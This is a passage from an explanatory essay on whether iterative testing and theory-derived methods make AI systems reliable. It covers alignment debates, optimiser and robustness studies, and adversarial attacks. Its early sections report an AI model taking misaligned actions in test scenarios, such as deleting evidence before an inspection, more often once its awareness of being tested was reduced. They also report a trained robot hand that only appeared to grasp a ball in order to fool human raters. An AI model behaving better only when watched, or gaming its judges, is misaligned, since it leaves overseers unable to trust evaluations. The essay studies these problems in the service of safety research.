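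More recently, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap and recorded each change to it. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into broader improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks, one idea it was considering, would be feasible in the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. An empirical strategy should produce changes of plan like these. But the postponed work was the more ambitious part, and AI continues to advance during the delay.

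The clearest recent evidence for repeated testing comes from Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Anthropic had AI agents work separately on ten measurable failures in small models. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect performance by repeatedly testing and revising their methods. Human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method, closed 20%. The 28 humans could not revise their submissions after seeing results, so the comparison suggests that being able to revise helps a great deal, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas.

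### What iteration needs

Repeated correction makes a system more reliable only under certain conditions:

- **Failures are visible.** Someone notices them and recognises them as failures.
- **Failures are survivable.** The damage is limited, and developers can still change the system afterwards.
- **Causes persist.** What developers learn from one system is still true of the next.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and tests can reveal 90 of them. If each round of testing and repair removes 30% of the remaining visible faults, about 3 of the 90 are left after ten rounds. The developers would record a 97% reduction, but about 13 faults would remain, including 10 that more testing would never reveal.

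Anthropic's automated researchers worked where all three conditions held. Tests for the failures already existed, and a small model in a laboratory could do little harm. The best methods also worked on tests that Anthropic had withheld from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the causes persisted over that range, but the leading models are far more than 4.7 times the size of the small ones.

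### How correction can hide failures

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that alignment will probably not meet these conditions. He reasoned that if ordinary iteration is enough, companies will do it anyway and we will probably survive, so researchers who want to improve our chances should concentrate on cases where iteration fails.

Wentworth's main example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. They fix some of the errors but also remove the code that reports the others, so the program now fails silently and nobody knows what to repair. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to a human judge. In one experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. The hand learned to stop between the ball and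 the camera, so it only appeared to hold it. The system didn't need to be clever to do this, since training favours any behaviour that judges mistake for success.

Developers may also fail to look for the right thing. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people took decades of large-scale use to appear, so no short laboratory test would have revealed them. We also can't always score what we want. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because she can see how he votes, but she can't learn how to help him decide well this way, because his vote doesn't show whether he made a good decision. Wentworth took the voting example from Christiano, who is much more hopeful about iteration.

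### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluation

Some of this happened to a leading model in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a test with 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model learns that it has been giving away a company's techniques and that an inspection is coming, and it can delete the evidence without leaving a record. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 took none. But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test.

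By the rule of three, that clean record would put Sonnet 4.5's failure rate below about 3%. When Anthropic's researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested and reran the same scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8–9%. The 3% limit was misleading because the model's good behaviour depended partly on its awareness of being tested.

The size of the effect varied with how the researchers reduced the model's test awareness, and most methods gave a rate of misaligned actions between 0% and 5%. Comparable changes unrelated to test awareness produced no misaligned actions, so the rise was probably not just due to general damage to the model. In another set of scenarios, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero throughout.

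Even with its awareness of being tested reduced, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, so at least part of the improvement seems to be real. Google DeepMind's team therefore went further than the evidence when it concluded that the original tests had measured this awareness instead of alignment, and that the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggested that recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more prominent. Still, the researchers could not show that they had removed all of this awareness, so the rate in real use could be higher than 8–9%.

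Anthropic suspects that the awareness grew because the company had extended its safety training to behaviour similar to what some of the tests measure. The 100 scenarios closely resembled ones used in that training. If Anthropic is right, the training corrected part of the problem and made the rest harder to find, as Wentworth had predicted.

In this case people did find it, partly because the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found such comments in 16.6% of its own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. A model that reacted to tests without mentioning them would have produced equally good test results and given much less warning. Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often recognised a related set of tests, and the company did not publish the full results because it did not trust them. So developers can also apply trial and correction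 to the tests.

### Making iteration safer

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to Wentworth, argues that he overlooked how people's earlier choices, including how they contain and test models, partly determine whether iteration works. The alternative is to solve alignment without experiments, and people have hardly ever solved a major scientific problem that way.

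The reply compares hidden failures to a familiar problem in statistics. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an unsafe model, and each has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of attempts. If each version has only a 0.25% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that any of the 20 passes by luck falls to about 5%. The reply suggests similar rules for alignment. The more often developers have retrained a model, the more closely they could examine it. They could also keep some tests they never train against, and abandon the whole process if a model fails one of them.

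These rules would make it harder for developers to mislead themselves by selection. They would help less with a model that recognises tests in general, because it may also recognise the tests kept in reserve.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that success is a matter of degree, since a technique such as RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. He argued that if alignment is moderately difficult, the extra progress could be enough to succeed, or could expose failures early enough for researchers to invent something better. Wentworth replied that companies already get a lot of iteration from customer complaints and bug reports. He thought it very unlikely that this iteration would be almost enough and that a little more research of the same kind would supply the rest. Ngo answered that such research could be the best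 choice even if it mattered in only 5% of cases.

Wentworth put the probability that iteration would fail to align human-level AI close to 1. His examples show several ways it can fail, but they do not justify a probability that high. To do so, they would have to show that nobody can get around any of these failures, and Anthropic partly got around one.

Another commenter pointed out that the speed of AI progress matters less than whether a catastrophe is reversible, and Wentworth agreed. Iteration may eventually reach a solution, but an irreversible failure limits the number of rounds. In the example with 100 faults, stopping after four rounds instead of ten would leave about 22 visible faults instead of 3. Slower progress allows more rounds, though the problem may change as systems become more capable.

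Max Harms later took up the dispute in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. He imagined a very careful team that starts with an AI of roughly human ability which mostly accepts correction, and tries to make it accept correction fully. He guessed that a sudden jump in ability had a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about what to aim for 70%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

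0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

This is a rough guess that assumes the three dangers are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. Harms thought the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagreed with Wentworth only about whether we already know that it would fail.

Their remaining disagreement was about measurement. Harms compared the team to a teacher who can't see inside a student's head but can still gather evidence of whether he understands algebra by setting harder questions, leaving the room and watching for cheating. Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring, and that it is "a coinflip" whether the evidence even moves them in the right direction. He thought fields make progress when enough of their customers can recognise a bad product.

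The tests on Sonnet 4.5 give some support to both. The original result of 0% understated how often the model would misbehave once it was less aware of being tested, but it was right about the direction, because Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4 both before and after the correction. This is a single case, though, and the model showed no sign of trying to deceive anyone.

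## Whether theory-derived learning methods beat heuristic ones

Wentworth and Harms disagreed about a kind of AI that nobody had built. In ordinary machine learning, researchers have often tried both theory-derived and heuristic methods on the same problem, and several large studies have compared them under controlled conditions.

When a theory-derived method does no better than a heuristic one, the theorem behind it may be false, or its assumptions may not hold for real networks. The theorem may also be true of real networks but concern a quantity other than the one users want.

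### Adam and its corrected version

An optimiser is the rule that decides how far to move each weight during training. The most popular one is Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015. It gives every weight its own step size. In simplified form,

step = −α × g / √v

where α is the learning rate, g is the gradient (the slope of the error as that weight changes) and v is a running average of recent values of g². A weight whose gradients are always small therefore still moves at a useful speed. Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam's average regret, here its error beyond that of the best fixed weights, shrinks to zero.

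*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) identifies a mistake in the proof and gives a very simple problem on which Adam fails. The problem has a single weight between −1 and 1, whose gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The gradients in each cycle add up to +1, so the weight should move left, to −1. If the latest step counts for 90% of v, then √v settles at about 2.87 when the gradient is 3, and at about 1.31 and 1.04 on the next two steps. With α = 1, Adam would move the weight left by 3/2.87, or about 1.05, and then right by a total of 1/1.31 + 1/1.04, or about 1.73, so the weight drifts to +1, the worst possible value.

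Adam fails here because it divides the one large gradient by roughly its own size. Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example √v stays at 2.87, so the weight moves left by 1.05 and right by only 0.70 in each cycle, and it reaches −1. They called AMSGrad a "new principled exponential moving average variant" and proved that its average regret shrinks to zero if the error is bowl-shaped and the gradients are bounded. It also did better than Adam in their small tests on image classifiers.

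Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, ran a much larger test, comparing fifteen popular optimisers on eight problems, with four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, in 53,760 training runs. They found no clear winner. Adam remained a strong choice, while AMSGrad performed badly with its default settings. Switching optimisers changed the results about as much as retuning or rerunning a single one. None of the eight problems involved transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

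Developers have trained many large language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, while the theoretical case against Adam has become stronger. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, proved that for every fixed choice of Adam's two memory settings, there is a problem on which its average regret doesn't shrink to zero. The same holds for AdamW. They note that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used settings to which even the earlier theorem applied, and that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

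These models trained successfully because developers start with a problem and tune the settings to suit it. In the theorem, the settings are fixed first, and the problem is then constructed so that they fail. Heilman and Mohanty cite work showing that suitable settings exist once the problem is fixed. The original theorem about Adam was false. The corrected one is true but concerns the wrong quantity, since a developer doesn't need an optimiser that works on every possible problem.

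### Muon and the limits of its explanation

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a better case for theory. A network stores most of its weights in matrices, and the gradient of each matrix is also a matrix, made up of separate directions with different strengths. If one direction has strength 10 and another 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so it moves about equally far along both.

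*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets out a derivation of this rule by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. It limits the update so that it cannot stretch any input by more than a fixed factor, then asks which permitted update lowers the error fastest. If the gradient is

G = UΣVᵀ

where Σ holds the strengths and U and V hold the directions, the answer is −UVᵀ. This is Muon's update, apart from its memory of earlier gradients.

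Inventors of new optimisers often claimed that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned eleven optimisers and tested them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (weights). They found that many of the claims depended on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest all treated weights as matrices, as Muon does, but they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on the largest models. An extrapolation suggested that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

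Developers have since used Muon on much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek chose it for most of the network because training was faster and more stable. The PyTorch team, which develops a software library for training networks, lists two other models that used it, Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters and GLM-5 with 744 billion. These companies did not publish a matched comparison at that size, but they had a strong financial reason to choose well, so the extrapolation was probably too pessimistic.

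The derivation may not explain Muon's success. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) introduces Kaon, an "absurd optimizer" that replaces the strengths with random numbers. Kaon closely matched Muon on small language models. The paper also proves a standard convergence guarantee for Kaon, so such a guarantee doesn't distinguish a sensible design from an absurd one. *Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (2025) shows that the theory covering Muon also covers Neon, which limits the update in a different way and performs far worse.

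The ranking also depends on what researchers measure:

- **Training time.** Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained very small models on one processor. Muon had the lower test error in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal time, AdamW did 3–7% better on language, because Muon's extra calculations took over half the training time. Faster implementations exist, so this result may not apply to large models.
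- **Batch size.** According to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), one of Muon's relatives had the lowest error with batches of 128,000 and another with batches of 2 million.
- **Performance after further training.** Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 small models and fine-tuned them on new tasks in about 29,000 runs. Muon always gave lower error before fine-tuning. With enough initial data, however, the AdamW models then learned the new task better and forgot less.

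The fine-tuning result matters most here, because developers also align a model by training it further. For models with 30 million parameters, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 words or word fragments of initial data per parameter. At 600 million parameters, it did so at only 10, fewer than the roughly 20 that researchers often recommend. An optimiser can therefore do better on the measure usually reported but worse on the one users care about.

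Theory did suggest one apparent improvement. Developers usually shrink all the weights slightly at every step, a practice called weight decay. This is puzzling, because other parts of a modern network rescale its signals, so doubling a weight matrix often changes almost nothing. Earlier theoretical work had concluded that weight decay controls how fast the matrix changes direction. The same step turns a smaller matrix more, just as a step of length 1 turns an arrow of length 10 by about 6 degrees but an arrow of length 100 by only 0.6.

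*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to design Hyperball, which fixes the length of the matrix and the size of each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, Hyperball raised Muon's speed advantage from about 10% to 20–30%. The best learning rate also changed less between small and large models, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reports that changing Muon's learning-rate schedule reproduces Hyperball's behaviour. If so, someone could have found the improvement by tuning. But this second paper also treats the rate of turning as the quantity that matters, which supports that part of the theory.

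### Two ways to limit a policy's changes

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A large update can ruin a policy that was working, and the ruined policy then collects poor data. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues proved a bound of the form

new performance ≥ estimated performance − C × D

where D is the largest change in the policy in any situation. If every update raises the right-hand side, performance never falls. However, C is enormous. If a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, C is about 40,000 times the largest gain or loss from a single action, so only tiny updates would qualify. Their practical method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), instead limits the average change to an amount that users find by experiment. The theorem is true, but it doesn't cover the method that people run.

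Two years later, Schulman and other colleagues proposed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which replaces TRPO's calculation with a simple cut-off. If an action with a probability of 10% turns out well, PPO stops rewarding increases in that probability once it reaches about 12%. PPO usually scored higher than TRPO and was easier to program, so it became a standard example of a heuristic beating a principled method.

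Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, showed that the comparison was unfair. The usual PPO code also rescaled rewards, lowered the learning rate over time and made other changes that papers treated as minor details. They tested both methods with and without these additions on simulated robots. The average rewards for two of the robots were:

| Method | Two-legged walker | Humanoid |
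|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 586 |

In their usual versions, PPO scored 806 on the humanoid and TRPO scored 586, but TRPO scored 1,030 when given the same additions as PPO. The usual comparison therefore doesn't show that the cut-off gives PPO its lead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that PPO performed just as well with its cut-off disabled. It also describes a study of 250,000 trained agents in which three such implementation details accounted for most of the variation in results.

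The two methods therefore performed about equally well, and neither the theorem nor the cut-off had much effect on the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm. PPO has still had more influence, partly because it is simpler. Later methods for training reasoning models, such as GRPO, keep PPO's cut-off.

### Wasserstein distance and image generation

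A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. A generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, proved that with an ideal discriminator, the generator minimises a standard measure of the distance between real and generated images. But this version often gave the generator a weak training signal, so they recommended a modified version, now called the non-saturating GAN.

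In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues argued that the original distance was the wrong one. If every real example is the number 0 and the generator always produces θ, the original distance is log 2 whether θ is 5 or 0.1, so it gives the generator no indication that 0.1 is closer. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the generated examples would have to move to match the real ones. In this example it equals |θ|, which falls steadily as θ approaches 0.

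*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared the Wasserstein GAN with several rivals under equal conditions. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. An improved version of the Wasserstein GAN did better than the non-saturating GAN on photographs of faces (about 30 versus about 55, where lower is better) but worse on handwritten digits (about 20 versus about 7).

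Arjovsky and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but training does not meet its assumptions. The argument against ordinary GANs assumes a perfect discriminator at every step, and real discriminators are far from perfect. William Fedus and colleagues later showed that non-saturating GANs can learn in cases where they should fail according to this argument. In the Wasserstein version, the second network is supposed to calculate the Wasserstein distance, but Jan Stanczuk and colleagues found in 2021 that it does so poorly, and that this failure seems to be part of why the method works.

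### Learning what stays the same

Some researchers have used theory to improve performance under distribution shift. Most training uses empirical risk minimisation, which lowers the average error on the training data. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network trained this way may learn to detect grass and then fail on a cow at the beach.

In 2019 Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It uses data from several environments, such as different countries, and looks for features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. The objective is

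minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for every e

Here Φ extracts features from an image, w turns the features into an answer, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The condition requires the same w to be best in every environment. A classifier that relies on grass should fail this condition, because the best weight on grass depends on how many of the cows in each environment live in fields. This objective is too hard to solve directly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty when a small rescaling of the network's output would reduce the error in any environment.

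"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on a problem that suited the theory. Handwritten digits were coloured so that the colour predicted the correct label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test digits and IRM about 67%, while guessing would score 50%.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) then tested their own method more broadly, comparing nine algorithms under the same conditions on seven image datasets, with three ways of choosing the final model. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation matched or beat the best published results. In the 2021 version of the paper, no other method averaged more than one percentage point above empirical risk minimisation.

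Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski explained much of this failure in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They analysed a model in which some features cause the label and others, the accidental features, only accompany it. If the relationships are linear, IRM finds the causal features only when there are more training environments than accidental features. With fewer environments, some combination of accidental features, such as grass, lighting and camera angle, can look equally predictive in every training environment and still fail in a new one. The datasets in the comparison had between two and five training environments, and photographs have far more than five accidental features.

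For nonlinear networks, they showed that a solution can almost satisfy IRM's condition but still behave like one from ordinary training on inputs that are very different from the training data. IRM thus fails because of its assumptions, and it can fail on the very inputs it was meant to handle. Its theory was still useful because it showed what kind of data would make the method work. Larger gains have since come from training on more varied data. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues found that such data was the main reason CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet, coped well with distribution shift.

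### Bayesian averaging and deep ensembles

A system can also be more reliable if it estimates its own uncertainty. Bayesian theory fully specifies how to do this. The developer assigns a prior probability to every possible setting of the weights, updates these probabilities on the data, and averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the updated probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Deep ensembles are a cruder alternative, in which a developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions.

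In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared these approaches on images, text and advertising data. They added increasing amounts of noise, blur and other corruptions to the images, then checked whether the models became less confident as they became less accurate. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were often enough. A model whose confidence was accurate on familiar inputs could be badly overconfident on corrupted ones.

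Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported a more direct problem for the theory in 2020. When they sampled weights according to the Bayesian probabilities, the predictions were worse than those from ordinary training. Predictions improved when they used a "cold posterior", which raises each probability to a power greater than one. For example, if one setting of the weights is four times as probable as another, squaring the probabilities makes it sixteen times as probable. Bayesian theory gives no reason to do this if the model and prior are right.

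In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a very large amount of computing power to calculate Bayesian averages much more accurately. These averages beat deep ensembles on familiar inputs, so the theory was right about those inputs, but only when there was enough computing power to follow it closely. The researchers also traced most of the cold-posterior effect to the common practice of training on altered copies of each image, which the standard Bayesian calculation doesn't account for.

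The accurate Bayesian averages did worse than ordinary training under distribution shift. Izmailov and colleagues explain this with a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to those pixels have no effect in training. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks these weights towards zero. Bayesian averaging leaves them as random as they were under the prior, because the training data provide no evidence about them. If noise later brightens the corners, the random weights corrupt the answer.

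Bayesian averaging is optimal on average if the prior describes the world correctly, but the usual prior for network weights is chosen mainly for convenience. The poor results here therefore don't count against Bayes' theorem. Some researchers defend ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages, but this can't explain why ensembles perform better under distribution shift, since more accurate approximations performed worse.

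### Bounds that exclude nothing

Theorists have also tried to prove how well a network will do on new data. In simplified form, a classical bound is

test error ≤ training error + √(p/n)

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the last term is √20, or about 4.5. The bound then allows a test error of 450%, although an error rate can't exceed 100%. It is vacuous, and it gets worse as networks grow, while in practice larger networks often do better.

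The bound is true but weak because it has to cover every network of that size, including the worst one that training could have produced. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels. The networks memorised the labels perfectly but could do no better than guessing on new images. A bound based only on the size of the network must allow for this outcome, even when the labels are real and the network has learned something useful.

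Even a vacuous bound might help developers choose between models if it ranked them correctly. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures, many derived from such bounds, on over 10,000 networks. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked the networks badly, and some tended to rank them in reverse. Measures of how much small changes to the weights raise the error did better. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues later found that every measure they tested failed under some conditions.

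Compression leads to much stronger bounds. If a network fits into b bits, using a code that someone fixed before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million parameters stored at 32 bits each and 50,000 examples, the last term is about 15, which is too large to be useful. If the network still works after being compressed to 10,000 bits, the term falls to 0.26 at 95% confidence. A network with no training errors would then have a test error of at most 26%.

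Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to prove the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2023. A year later they extended the bounds to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters by treating each word or word fragment as a separate piece of evidence. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived bounds that help explain why larger models generalise better when their training data grow in proportion. These are advances on a problem that looked hopeless ten years ago. However, the bounds concern how well a model predicts the next word of text like its training data, so they don't limit how often it gives dangerous advice.

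### Where theory won

Theory has also produced methods that almost everyone uses. Before training, developers set a network's weights to small random numbers, and the size of these numbers matters in a deep network. Neurons that replace negative signals with zero halve the strength of the signal (its mean square) on average. If the random weights don't compensate, the strength falls by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, after 30 layers. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that weights with a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, keep the strength constant. A 30-layer network learned with their rule but didn't learn at all with an older one.

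Greg Yang and colleagues solved a related problem. Developers can't afford to test many learning rates on a large model, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Yang studied networks as their layers become infinitely wide and worked out how to adjust the initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay almost the same as a network gets wider. In 2022 his team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as training the large model.

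Diffusion models, which generate images using a method derived from theory, succeeded where Wasserstein GANs had not, but they worked well only after a heuristic change. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues derived them in 2015 from ideas in thermodynamics. The model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues made the method competitive with GANs, which it has since largely replaced. The derivation specified how much each level of noise should count in training, but Ho and colleagues got better images by ignoring those weights, improving their image-quality score from 13.5 to 3.2 (lower is better).

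The theories about initial weights and learning rates may have succeeded because they addressed a narrow question, how signals or updates grow with the size of a network, and because a short experiment could check the answer. IRM was meant to solve a much broader problem, and its first test fit the theory's assumptions more closely than real photographs do.

### Why famous cases can mislead

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often theory-derived methods succeed. People remember PPO and Adam because it is surprising when a heuristic method outperforms one derived from theory. They forget the heuristics that failed, which often never reach publication. People can also overlook theory's successes. The rule for setting initial weights from He et al. is now an ordinary option in software, and many people who use it have never seen the derivation.

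The number of attempts matters too. Suppose researchers try 1,000 heuristic methods, of which 2% succeed, and 50 theory-derived ones, of which 10% succeed. Then 20 of the 25 successful methods are heuristic, although a theory-derived method was five times as likely to succeed. Even the large study by Schmidt and colleagues leaves out most of the failures, because they listed over a hundred optimisers and tested only the fifteen they judged most popular.

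Many methods are also hard to classify. Adam came with a convergence proof, so a reader in 2015 could reasonably have called it principled. PPO developed from TRPO, and might not have limited policy changes without the earlier theorem. In a fairer test, researchers would list methods before anyone knew how they performed, have independent judges classify the reasons behind them, and give each method the same tuning budget.

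The choice of tests may also put principled methods at a disadvantage. These studies mostly measured average performance, either on familiar inputs or under shifts that nobody had designed to defeat a particular model. Such tests don't measure the added benefit of a guarantee that covers every permitted input, like the one for the grid controller.

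## Whether guarantees hold when someone attacks the system

In image recognition and training-data privacy, researchers have attacked both heuristic defences and defences derived from a proof. They have recently begun to do the same to defences for AI agents that read untrusted text.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a cat as a lorry, even though a person still sees a cat. Researchers limit the size of the alteration, commonly by letting the attacker change each colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on a scale of about 256. In the usual threat model, the attacker also has the network's weights and a full description of the defence.

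Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They excluded two others that came with proofs about their security. Seven of the nine relied, sometimes unintentionally, on hiding the information that standard attacks use. This made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven, when used alone, to 0%.

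In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it against attacks designed to beat it, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and broke every one. For example, one group had reported more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits even when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues typically needed to change about 15 pixels to fool it, the same number as for a network with no defence.

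The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all heuristic defences. But they were chosen before the outcome was known, and all thirteen had passed peer review, so the result is strong evidence that the inventors' own tests were a poor guide to security.

One of the thirteen defences came with a large amount of theory and many proofs, but Tramèr and colleagues found that most of this mathematics had little to do with the defence itself. None of the proofs showed that it would resist an attack, though a reader could easily have called the method principled.

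### Why adversarial training lasted

The defence that held up best in 2018 was adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had given it. The developer trains the network on altered images as well as, or instead of, the originals. The objective is

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y, θ) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training image, y is its correct label and δ is any alteration within the limit. Ordinary training leaves out the "max". Suppose the network's loss on a photograph is 0.1, but rises to 4 on the worst permitted version. Ordinary training treats this photograph as almost solved, while adversarial training works on the 4.

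The method is principled in the sense that its objective follows directly from a definition of robustness. But it has no guarantee, because nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network. Training uses the worst version that a search finds, and a better search might find a worse one.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results that Madry's team had reported for adversarial training. Under attack, the network still classified 47% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A related method that used a search that took less computation during training classified only 15% correctly, even though the attacker's changes were limited to half the size. A clear objective therefore seems to help only if developers pursue it thoroughly. Tramèr and colleagues later found that many attempts to combine adversarial training with a new defence gave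 less protection than adversarial training alone.

Adversarial training probably succeeded because it trains the network on the same problem that attackers try to exploit. The seven defences that relied on hidden information made particular attacks fail without making the network's answers more stable. But adversarial training depends heavily on its threat model, since training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others.

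### A certificate for small changes

Some researchers wanted to stop the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until somebody finds a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that applies to any classifier, however messy. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. That answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

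R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then

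R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

We measure the size of an alteration by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, counting the full range from dark to bright as 1. An attacker limited to an alteration of size 0.64 could change one value by 163 steps out of 255, a hundred values by 16 steps each, or a thousand by 5 each.

The proof works because altering the image by a distance d only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case for any classifier, the probability of the original answer falls from p_A to

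Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. If d is 0.5, this is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, so the original answer still wins the vote. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and beyond that the answer could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The guarantee is also partly statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network and the user has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the user can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 0.3% of all possible copies would get a different one. When σ is 0.5, this limits R to about 1.4.

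Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate that reaches at least that radius.

| Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
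| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

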